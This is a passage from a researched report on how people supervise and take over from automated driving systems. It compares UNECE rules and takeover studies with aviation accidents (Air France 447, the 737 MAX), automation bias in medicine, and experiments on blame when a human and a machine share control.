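The regulation also specifies what the driver must do before the system switches off. During a takeover request, she can deactivate it in two main ways besides using the off switch. She can hold the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating hard enough to override the system, or she can just take hold of the wheel if the system confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, if she is looking at the mirrors, or if her head movements are mainly directed towards the driving.

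This is a better safeguard than accepting any first input. If a startled driver stamps on the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering itself. Grabbing the wheel should not give full control back to a driver who is still looking at her phone. The system may also weaken or block an input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision.

But these checks cover only her eyes and hands, the second and third steps of the takeover, not whether she understands the scene. The regulation does not require her to have seen the lorry, and it leaves the manufacturer to specify how the system confirms that she is attentive. In Philadelphia, the Ford's monitoring system classed its driver as attentive with high confidence while she was probably looking at a phone.

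After the system turns off, the car may still correct the driver's steering for a while, gradually reducing that help as she gets used to the wheel again. Emergency braking and stability control must remain available. These functions can limit the damage from a poor first input in the seconds when the driver may legally be back in charge but has only begun to take in her surroundings.

The United Nations is still changing its rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists another supplement to the 2023 version of Regulation 157 as adopted. In June 2026, a UN forum approved a new regulation for what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk" and continuously monitor its performance, according to The Korea Herald's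 *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

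## Which designs make supervision and takeover safer?

A Level 3 car must handle a driver who responds late or not at all. A Level 2 car depends on its driver already watching the road, so its designers have to keep her watching, most directly by checking where she is looking.

### Watching the driver's eyes

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations' approval rules for Level 2 systems, requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The driver counts as visually disengaged when she looks away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines those areas but may not include the dashboard. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond by these deadlines:

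| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the warning, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to steer without assistance | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

A similar sequence applies if she takes her hands off the wheel. If the car starts an emergency stop more than once in a journey, it must not let her switch the system back on until she restarts the car.

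These deadlines suit a driver who has fallen asleep or is reading, but a driver who looks down for four seconds at a time never reaches the first one. UNECE accepts a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds, as did the Ford in the San Antonio crash. It also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but does not specify how much longer. The San Antonio driver looked away for four of the last five seconds before the crash. If the timer had paused during his glances at the road instead of restarting, it would have counted only those four seconds, so he would have reached a five-second limit only if the timer had also included earlier glances away.

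Gaze is also an imperfect sign of attention. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Feng adds that a prompt changes what the recorded gaze means. If a driver looks at a row of cones because the car has just asked her to, she may have understood the situation or may only be complying.

Finding examples of failed monitoring is much easier than measuring how well monitoring works. The regulation sets requirements but contains no crash results. A good test would compare otherwise identical cars with and without the camera.

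The rules are also changing. The original text requires hands on the wheel and reserves space for hands-off rules. The United Nations (2025) reports that amendments became binding on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that would revise the criteria for visual engagement.

### Keeping the system where it works

A manufacturer can also confine a system to conditions it handles well. SAE International's definitions don't require a Level 2 feature to check its own limits, but UNECE says the feature must "aim to" detect them, switch to standby when it crosses one, and warn the driver in advance if it detects one coming. UNECE uses "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If the system can't detect a particular limit, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe.

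Speed is one of the easier limits to enforce. Under the regulation, when the car detects a lower speed limit, its maximum speed normally drops, and the driver cannot set it to always exceed the limit by a chosen margin. This might have slowed the Ford in the Philadelphia roadworks if the car had recognised the lower limit. However, the manufacturer may let drivers reject each reduction, and a driver can always press the accelerator.

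Restricting a system to approved conditions does not protect against dangers that arise within those conditions. In San Antonio, the Ford was on an approved motorway on a clear evening, and the danger was a stopped car. Each limit also creates another handover. If the system switches off on a bend because the lane markings have worn away, a driver looking at her phone has to steer at once. UNECE therefore requires the system to avoid suddenly losing steering support as the car drifts over a lane line, and to warn the driver.

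### Showing how sure the system is

A car could show its driver how confident the system is, for instance with a bar that shrinks in heavy rain. This would give the driver some warning before the system disengaged. UNECE requires the car to report its current mode, any faults and the limits it detects, but not its confidence.

The bar can only show uncertainty that the system registers. A car that has not detected a stationary vehicle may therefore show a full bar as it approaches. The driver also has to look at the bar, and if it is on the dashboard, checking it means looking away from the road.

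The evidence on such displays is discouraging, though much of it comes from outside driving. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on its silence, over other available evidence. In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitute ingredients with an AI's help. Showing them the AI's uncertainty or a simple explanation did less to stop them following wrong advice than making them think before accepting it. On driving, Feng cautions, citing other research, that people may rate takeover information more highly without becoming more aware of the road.

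### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

Suppose a driver is reading while their car approaches a stopped lorry it has not detected. The car displays "Continuing: lane clear for 200 metres". Because the message gives a reason, it sounds as if the car has checked the lane. A driver who would have looked at the road after seeing only "Continuing" might now keep reading.

Romeo and Conti found several ways this can happen. People may treat the existence of an explanation as proof that the system is competent, or use the explanation as a shortcut. When 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps showing what had influenced the AI, they tended to concentrate on the highlighted areas. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, although the overall differences between groups were not significant. Complicated explanations can also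 use up the attention people need to check the advice. Very simple ones avoid this but leave out the information that would expose a mistake.

Explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance on an AI, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in a maze-solving experiment with 731 people. They argued that people use an explanation if it saves them enough effort on a hard task. By that reasoning, a car might do better to project an outline around every vehicle it has detected than to display a sentence, because the driver could compare the outlines with the road at a glance. But she would have to notice when an outline was missing, and Matzen and colleagues found that people have more trouble spotting what an AI has missed than spotting its false alarms.

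Romeo and Conti propose designs that make people check an AI's advice themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tried three: showing the AI's advice only on request, making people wait for it, and having them decide before they saw it. These methods worked as well as explanations when the AI was right and better when it was wrong, but people found them more tiring and trusted them less. When doctors decided first in a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, some clung to their initial judgement, while others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them.

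A doctor can write down her own diagnosis before she sees the system's, but a driver with seven seconds before a collision has little time to do the same. Agudo and colleagues suggest a version that is easier to apply to driving, in which the person makes the main decisions and the AI warns of possible errors. That would mean driving by hand, with collision warnings and emergency braking as backup.

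### Adapting the takeover request

At Level 3, the car could adjust how early and where it requests a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint studied the timing in a simulator at Delft University of Technology (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025). Fifty-seven people travelled along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. They watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one, up to two steps back. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped and displayed a takeover request, seven seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. The participants had to change lanes, pass the crash and pull back in.

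Each person did this nine times, once for each combination of three memory tasks and three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre). Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, people braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt more pressed for time. Harder memory tasks also affected how close they came to a collision and how much risk they felt, but did not significantly affect how they braked or steered.

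Liang and colleagues focus on the takeover buffer, the part of the time budget that remains after the driver's first deliberate input. People did best with a buffer of five or six seconds and generally wanted a total budget longer than seven seconds. They propose predicting a driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get a total of 8.35 seconds. These budgets matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with a 13% smaller average error.

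This is weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. Every takeover had the same seven-second budget, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within two. They may have done well because they were skilled or alert, and giving slower drivers more time might not have the same effect. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues did vary the time left, from three to six seconds, and participants preferred four.

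Seven seconds is also a weak baseline, because most people want more time. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have matched their preferences just as well. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on real roads, and the rule would exceed that only for drivers predicted to need more than 4.7 seconds to take over. The rule's budget also drops oddly at a predicted takeover time of three seconds. A driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 would get 8.40.

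Nobody in the experiment drove with the adaptive rule, and it can't help when the car detects an obstacle late.

Gomaa and colleagues ran two simulator studies to find out what a car should adapt. In one, 29 people did tasks on a tablet until a takeover request appeared seven seconds before a collision. The request appeared either in their line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a lower screen beside the steering wheel. Participants missed 3 requests on the windscreen and 15 on the lower screen. A group of 15 people who spent less time looking at the road missed 14 of these 18 requests, 12 of them on the lower screen. The other 14 people reacted almost equally fast on both displays.

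The windscreen worked at least as well for both groups, so a car could show every takeover request there. This would be simpler than watching the driver's gaze and moving the request to the windscreen only when she is absorbed in something else.

In the other study, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. The time available affected how demanding they found the takeover, but had no significant effect on where they looked or on brain activity, which the researchers used as another measure of workload. There was no obstacle ahead, and some people waited until the countdown had run out.

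Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer time budgets and windscreen displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter time budgets and lower displays for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. The advice for hazardous takeovers conflicts with their own display study, in which every event was hazardous and the windscreen display had its clearest advantage in simple surroundings, where it cut reaction time by about 0.75 seconds. "Complex" also meant the city in one study and faster country roads in the other. As in Delft, the researchers compared fixed settings, and no car adapted to its driver.

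A car that talks could adapt its request as the driver responds. Feng describes one that asks a driver to pause her film and look at roadworks. She glances up and says she is ready, which could mean she understands the scene or wants to be cooperative. Asking her which lane is open would be a better test, but would take time and attention she needs for driving.

### Training and names

Drivers could also learn the system's limits in advance. UNECE requires manufacturers to publish free, non-technical information about a system's abilities, its limits and how to override it, but accepts that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information.

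Showing people a system's failures may work better than telling them to be careful. Romeo and Conti's review describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. The review therefore recommends training with examples of both correct and incorrect output. A car dealer's demonstration drive probably shows mostly the strengths. In another experiment, on choosing job candidates, people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they knew it could be wrong, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Reminding drivers in a manual that they are responsible may therefore do little to make them supervise more carefully.

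A little training might do harm. Among 9,000 people who classified aircraft with an AI's help, those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the most knowledge relied on it appropriately. The researchers did not assign people's levels of knowledge, so other differences between these people may explain the pattern. A software update can also make the training examples obsolete.

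Many people see a product's name but never open the manual. A driver who buys a car with a feature called "self-driving" may expect it to drive itself, and each uneventful trip will seem to confirm that. A UNECE regulation prohibits manufacturers' documentation from misleading consumers about a system's abilities or level of automation. The regulation's introduction says that marketing should also avoid terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

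It is harder to show that a better name changes how people drive. The brands in the IIHS survey of owners differed in their systems as well as their names, and Inie and colleagues tested wording only on people choosing between invented products. A direct test would give drivers identical cars, vary only the name of the driving system, and track their gaze for several months. A modest name is not enough to prevent overreliance. "BlueCruise" sounds like a form of cruise control, yet the NTSB found overreliance in both crashes.

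### Keep the driver engaged, or stop depending on her

Most of these remedies assume that a person should remain part of the safety system. UNECE takes this position for Level 2, where the driver keeps full responsibility and is supposed to compensate for whatever the system can't do, such as follow some traffic rules that vary between countries. The advantage is that an imperfect system can be useful now, on many kinds of road, while a person deals with situations its designers did not foresee.

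The opposing case is that people are poor at supervising automation and get worse at it as the software improves. UNECE itself warns that drivers supervise less as a system improves. It lists reduced driver workload as a benefit of these systems, but also requires sensors to check that the driver is still supervising. On this view, engineers should build a system that can bring the vehicle to safety without human help, as at Level 4, and restrict it to roads where it can do so, so that no one has to look up from a film and make sense of motorway traffic within seconds.

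An unsupervised system has no driver to catch its errors. Suppose a supervised system makes 10 dangerous errors per million kilometres and drivers catch 90% of them, leaving one that causes a crash. An unsupervised system is safer only if it makes fewer than one such error per million kilometres. If drivers catch only half, it can make up to five without causing more crashes. An unsupervised system therefore has to be much more capable to replace drivers where driver monitoring works well than where drivers have mostly stopped watching.

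The choice therefore depends on how many errors drivers catch on a particular kind of road, which crash records do not show. It also depends on how safely the car can stop by itself. Level 3 relies on both the driver and the automatic stop. Even at Level 2, UNECE requires the car to stop if the driver ignores every warning. This protects a driver who has fainted on a clear road, but a car that has not detected a stationary lorry ahead may hit it before the 18 seconds are up.

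## Do aviation and medicine show the same problems?

Airline pilots supervised automation long before drivers did, and some doctors now read scans alongside software that also assesses them. Both groups have far more training than drivers. If they make the same mistakes, training alone is unlikely to solve the problem for drivers.

The three accidents below show how professionals cope when automation stops suddenly or does the wrong thing. The aircraft used conventional automation, not AI, so the accidents are not evidence about learned software.

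### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet (10.7 km) with 228 people on board. The captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received speeds that did not match, and the autopilot switched itself off. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

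| Time after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| At once | An alarm sounds, and the pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

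An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying had raised it, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. He mostly kept pulling back on the controls after the stall warning began.

The pilot had his hand on the controls almost immediately, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in most driving experiments, but his first movements were abrupt and much too large. The BEA attributes this to surprise, which it considers a normal reaction for any crew, and to a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It had more difficulty explaining why he kept the nose up, and offers several possible reasons, including that he was absorbed in levelling the wings.

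The pilots got little help from the cockpit displays and alarms. The screen listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identified the speed measurements as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear that they were flying too fast. An alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Guidance bars on the display disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose.

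The stall warning was misleading in one respect. Its designers had made it ignore the angle of the wings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. In normal operation the A330's computers prevent stalls, but they had dropped that protection when they lost reliable airspeed readings, at the same moment as the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to work out that the protection was gone from a warning about "alternate law", the name of the backup control mode.

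Other crews had responded similarly. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. None carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed.

### Why the backup failed

All three pilots had done an unreliable airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous year or so, but it included none of the error messages that appeared on the night. The co-pilots had never practised the procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude. Pilots in a simulator also usually know that something is about to go wrong.

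Hours in the cockpit are a poor measure of practice at flying by hand. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours. Most of the remaining time would have been cruise, with the autopilot on. He had spent hundreds of hours in the conditions that led to the accident without learning to fly by hand in them, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

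The BEA's most general criticism is of the assumption that a crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then find the right procedure. These steps depend on each other. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies, both will fail once in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same surprise causes both failures. A Level 3 car has a similar weakness if the fault that triggers a takeover request also impairs the car's ability to stop by itself.

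The second pilot was also a safeguard, and he was partly effective. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. But he never specified an angle or an altitude, and the A330's small side-mounted control sticks make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing. He later took control without announcing it, and his colleague took it back almost immediately, also without announcing it. The captain had not clearly told them who was in charge, and control was as unclear between the two pilots as it can be between a person and a machine.

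Seventeen years after the crash, the courts are still deciding who was responsible. Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

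That verdict is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. It also goes further than the BEA, whose list of causes includes both the pilots' actions and the failures behind them. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, so its findings serve a different purpose from the verdict.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

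The Air France pilots lost their automation. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to fight theirs.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up further when the nose was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed the wings at too steep an angle to the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

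A rule this simple can be explained in a paragraph, but the explanation helps only pilots who have read it. According to Euronews (2019), Indonesia's final report on the first accident found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with one sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

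A different crew had encountered the same sensor error on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut its electrical power with a pair of switches. He turned the power back on, saw the problem return, cut it again and flew to the destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. So a crew could survive the fault without understanding MCAS, but Boeing's safety case depended on crews handling the fault reliably.

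The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also found those switches. On 10 March 2019 their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. After two automatic movements they discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. According to the flight data, they probably restored the power about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

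The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* traces the problem to how Boeing had tested pilots' responses. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots felt no shaking column and saw no alerts about speed or altitude. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it at once. It therefore classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this class determined how much protection the design needed.

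The crews on the three real flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing was following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, so the NTSB addressed its recommendations to the FAA and did not limit them to one aircraft. Researchers who measure takeover times can make the same mistake, because a simulator volunteer who deals with one hazard after one clear chime is in a situation closer to that of Boeing's test pilots than to that of the Lion Air crew.

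Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only when both sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading, and can always be overpowered by pilots using the control column. It also updated its manuals and training. The design changes matter more, because they remove most of the need for pilots to diagnose a problem quickly. The software was not the only cause, however. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Euronews mentions maintenance problems among them.

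### Pilots and drivers compared

| | Air France 447 | Lion Air 610 | Driver of a Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could take over | Two, then three | Two | Usually one |
| Training | Professional licences, courses on the aircraft type, regular checks | The same, but not on MCAS malfunctions | An ordinary driving licence and perhaps a manual |
| Time available | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning, over 4 minutes to impact | Roughly 8 minutes from the first MCAS movement | Ordinarily 10 seconds or more before the car begins to stop, less if the road is blocked |

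The Air France pilots had every advantage in this table and still lost control. Drivers may still be able to take over safely because, although they have less time than pilots, they also have less to work out. At night and in cloud, the pilots could know their speed and attitude only from instruments, some of which were wrong. A driver who looks up can usually see the cones.

She can also reach a safe state, because a car can stop. An aircraft in cruise can't stop, but it has nothing directly ahead of it. The A330 would have almost held its altitude by itself for a while, so the crew needed only small corrections to keep the wings level and, before long, more engine power. The best response to losing the autopilot was gentle and fairly slow, whereas a slow response on a motorway with a blocked lane may come too late.

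### When a doctor has time to check

Most medical AI leaves the clinician in control. It marks a suspicious area on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, and the clinician decides what to do. She usually has minutes to decide, rather than the seconds a driver has, and can look at the image again or ask a colleague. She also has a professional duty of care to the patient, whatever the software suggests. If time pressure were the main reason people miss automation's errors, doctors should miss far fewer of them than drivers do.

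Experiments with radiologists suggest that time is not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Radiologists at every level of experience were right much less often when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were the least affected. The mammogram experiment with heatmaps that Romeo and Conti review offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

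This is automation bias, and it can exist even when the AI does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of scans. With an AI's advice she is right 95% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The result over 1,000 scans depends on how accurate the AI is:

| AI's accuracy | Scans she gets right with the AI | Scans she gets right alone |
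|---|---|---|
| 90% | 885 | 800 |
| 80% | 820 | 800 |
| 70% | 755 | 800 |

The radiologist breaks even when the AI is right about 77% of the time. An experiment with planted errors can show that doctors follow bad advice, but not whether a hospital would be better off without the AI, because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. The same system could also improve her accuracy in one clinic and reduce it in another where the AI is less accurate.

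The opposite error is common in medicine too. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* links clinicians' habit of overriding medication warnings to a higher risk of prescribing errors. It recommends showing clinicians which patients a system is intended for and where its data came from. Unlike a driver responding to a takeover request, a radiologist has time to read that information before she relies on the system's advice.

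### Losing the skill

Doctors who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live picture. The researchers compared colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres started using it routinely. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in a smaller share of the later colonoscopies.

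The study was observational, so a change in the endoscopists' workload or patients could explain some or all of the difference. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since some had colonoscopies with the AI's help. But it measures how well endoscopists performed on real patients after using AI in practice, which a simulator cannot do.

This case differs from Air France 447. Endoscopists may have lost a skill they once used daily, whereas the Air France co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had little of that skill to lose. Drivers are probably more like the pilots. Someone who automates her motorway driving still parks and drives through town, which should preserve her basic skills. But she lacks practice at taking over at 110 km/h in front of an obstacle, and may never have had any.

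Hospitals and airlines can maintain people's manual skills more easily than carmakers can. A clinic can schedule some examinations without AI, and an airline can send its pilots back to the simulator. No one can require car owners to drive every tenth journey by hand, and even that would not give them practice in handling emergencies.

### What jurors make of disagreement

A clinician who makes the final decision can also be sued for it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had detected the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist.

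The jurors' response isn't unreasonable, even though the radiologist made the same error in both versions and a strict reading of her duty might suggest the same verdict. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to avoid the harm. Whether she was careless depends on how often such warnings are right. If nine out of ten are false alarms, dismissing one is much easier to defend, which may be why the error rates mattered.

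The result could still make automation bias worse. A radiologist who expects jurors to hold it against her if she overrules an AI has a reason to follow its advice even when she doubts it. Her reading then stops being an independent check, which is the reason for keeping her in charge. However, the participants read a written case and did not hear witnesses as a jury would, and the experiment did not test whether radiologists change their behaviour. The result also does not transfer directly to driving, because a driver may have had no advice to reject. The nearest equivalent is a driver who ignored the car's alerts, as the Ford driver in San Antonio did, but most experiments on blame in driving test shared control instead.

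### What carries over

The finding that carries over best is that experts can still follow a machine that is wrong. Radiologists did so even when they had time to think, and the Air France pilot may have followed the guidance bars into the stall. More experienced radiologists were less affected, so training is worthwhile, but in all three fields a design is unsafe if it relies on the human to catch every error.

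Aviation and driving also share bad assumptions about the human backup. Boeing tested its pilots without the alarms that would sound in a real failure, and Air France's exercises did not take pilots by surprise. Carmakers and regulators who rely on takeover times from alert volunteers risk making the same mistake, and they have less excuse because the aviation reports are public.

Response speed matters much less outside driving. A radiologist can take another minute, and the Air France crew would probably have done better with a slower, smaller first control movement. Rules such as a ten-second minimum before an automatic stop are therefore specific to driving, where the driver has only a limited distance in which to respond.

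Remedies depend on the form of control. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may suit a radiologist, but it doesn't help a pilot or driver who must take over the whole task at once. The more promising approach for them is to limit what the automation can do when it is wrong, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS, so that the person taking over has a smaller problem to solve.

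## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine share control?

Most people learn about a crash involving an automated car from a few paragraphs of news, without seeing the car's data or hearing anyone question the driver. Psychologists imitate this by giving people a short written story and asking how much blame each party deserves. The answers suggest whom the public would blame, but they don't settle who deserves blame, which is a moral question.

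In the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. A rumour soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there was no evidence for this. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) investigated whether this reaction reflected a general tendency to blame the human when both human and machine fail.

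### Two drivers in one car

The stories involve a man called Hank on a mountain road. In one version, a "robocar" is driving and Hank is a passenger who can override it. The car comes round a bend, detects a pedestrian in its lane and brakes, but the brakes fail. It could still move into the empty lane beside it, but it stays in its lane. Hank decides not to override it, and the pedestrian dies.

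Awad and colleagues call it a missed intervention when the primary driver, who is driving, makes a mistake and the secondary driver, who is monitoring, fails to correct it. In a bad intervention, the primary driver correctly stays in lane, but the secondary driver overrides that decision and swerves into a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver has made a mistake.

The experimenters varied who held each role. In some versions a machine drove while a human monitored it, much like a Level 2 car. In others a human drove while a machine stood by to override, much like a car with a powerful emergency system. Other versions had two humans, two machines, or one driver alone. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each party was and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were similar, so the researchers combined them, and "blame" in their results means the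 combined rating.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. In the first study, with 786 people in the United States, a human who wrongly overrode the machine scored 86.9 for blame, and a machine that wrongly overrode the human scored 83.9. The primary drivers, who had done nothing wrong, scored 16 and 19.

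### When both make a mistake

A second study, with 779 people, added cars with a single driver. These are the average ratings when nobody swerved to save the pedestrian:

| Who was in control | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human driving, machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

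In both shared cars, people blamed the human more than the machine, although the two had made the same mistake. The machine behaves identically in the last two rows, which differ only in whether Hank can override it. When he can, his blame more than doubles and the machine's falls by 16 points.

The human does not seem to get extra blame for working with a machine. In the first study, a human who failed to correct a machine scored 72.7, and one who failed to correct another human scored 74.0. But the machine's rating drops when its partner is a human. A machine that drove badly scored about 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did. People rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being the weaker driver.

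Awad and Levine (2020), the journal version of this work, gives the overall gap between human and machine as 16.9 points in the first study and 17.5 in the second. The 2018 version gave 17.3 and 13.3. The figure for the second study rose because the 2018 version compared only primary drivers (72.8 against 59.5), while the 2020 version averages that gap with the 21.7-point gap between secondary drivers.

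The gap was much smaller than 17 points in some of the other studies. In the third study, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it was less clear what counted as a mistake. When the car stayed on course and killed five, the 2018 analysis found no significant difference between human and machine, while the journal version found one of 3.6 points. The journal version also reports two further studies, with 375 and 2,000 people, which found gaps of 10.7 and 2.6 points. People blamed the human more in all five studies, but the gap was smallest in the largest sample.

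Some of the blame on the "machine" is probably for the failed brakes rather than for the software keeping the car in its lane. When Hank drove an ordinary car alone and failed to swerve after the brakes failed, the car or its maker still scored 36.3. In a story with no brake failure, where he swerved into someone for no reason, the car or its maker scored 17.6.

### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly avoid

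Hank had a chance to save the pedestrian and decided not to take it. Real supervisors rarely fail this way. The Ford driver in San Antonio kept looking at his navigation screen and probably never realized he had a decision to make.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, wrote stories closer to that case. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each person read about a driver called Robyn, whose car had been driving itself successfully for a long time. The car met an unknown situation and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. There were five versions of what Robyn had been doing:

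- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans

Participants rated how well Robyn could deal with the situation, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were, all out of 100. In the statistical model that Beckers and colleagues fitted, the average ability rating was about 75 for the attentive Robyn and 41 for the distracted ones. But people who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash did not hold Robyn less responsible, or shift blame to the car or the manufacturer. In the same model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below the driver's.

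People blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than the attentive one. Whether the driver, Robyn, had chosen the distraction made no significant difference, so people judged a wandering mind about as harshly as reading the news.

In the fifth version, Beckers and colleagues classify the daydream as a long distraction, which they define as lasting minutes, but the printed wording has Robyn inattentive "for a few seconds". This may be a slip in the published table. If participants read those words, however, only one of the two "long" stories described a long distraction, so the study, which found no significant effect of duration, was a poor test of whether duration affects blame. The main result holds either way, because people blamed the driver most in every version.

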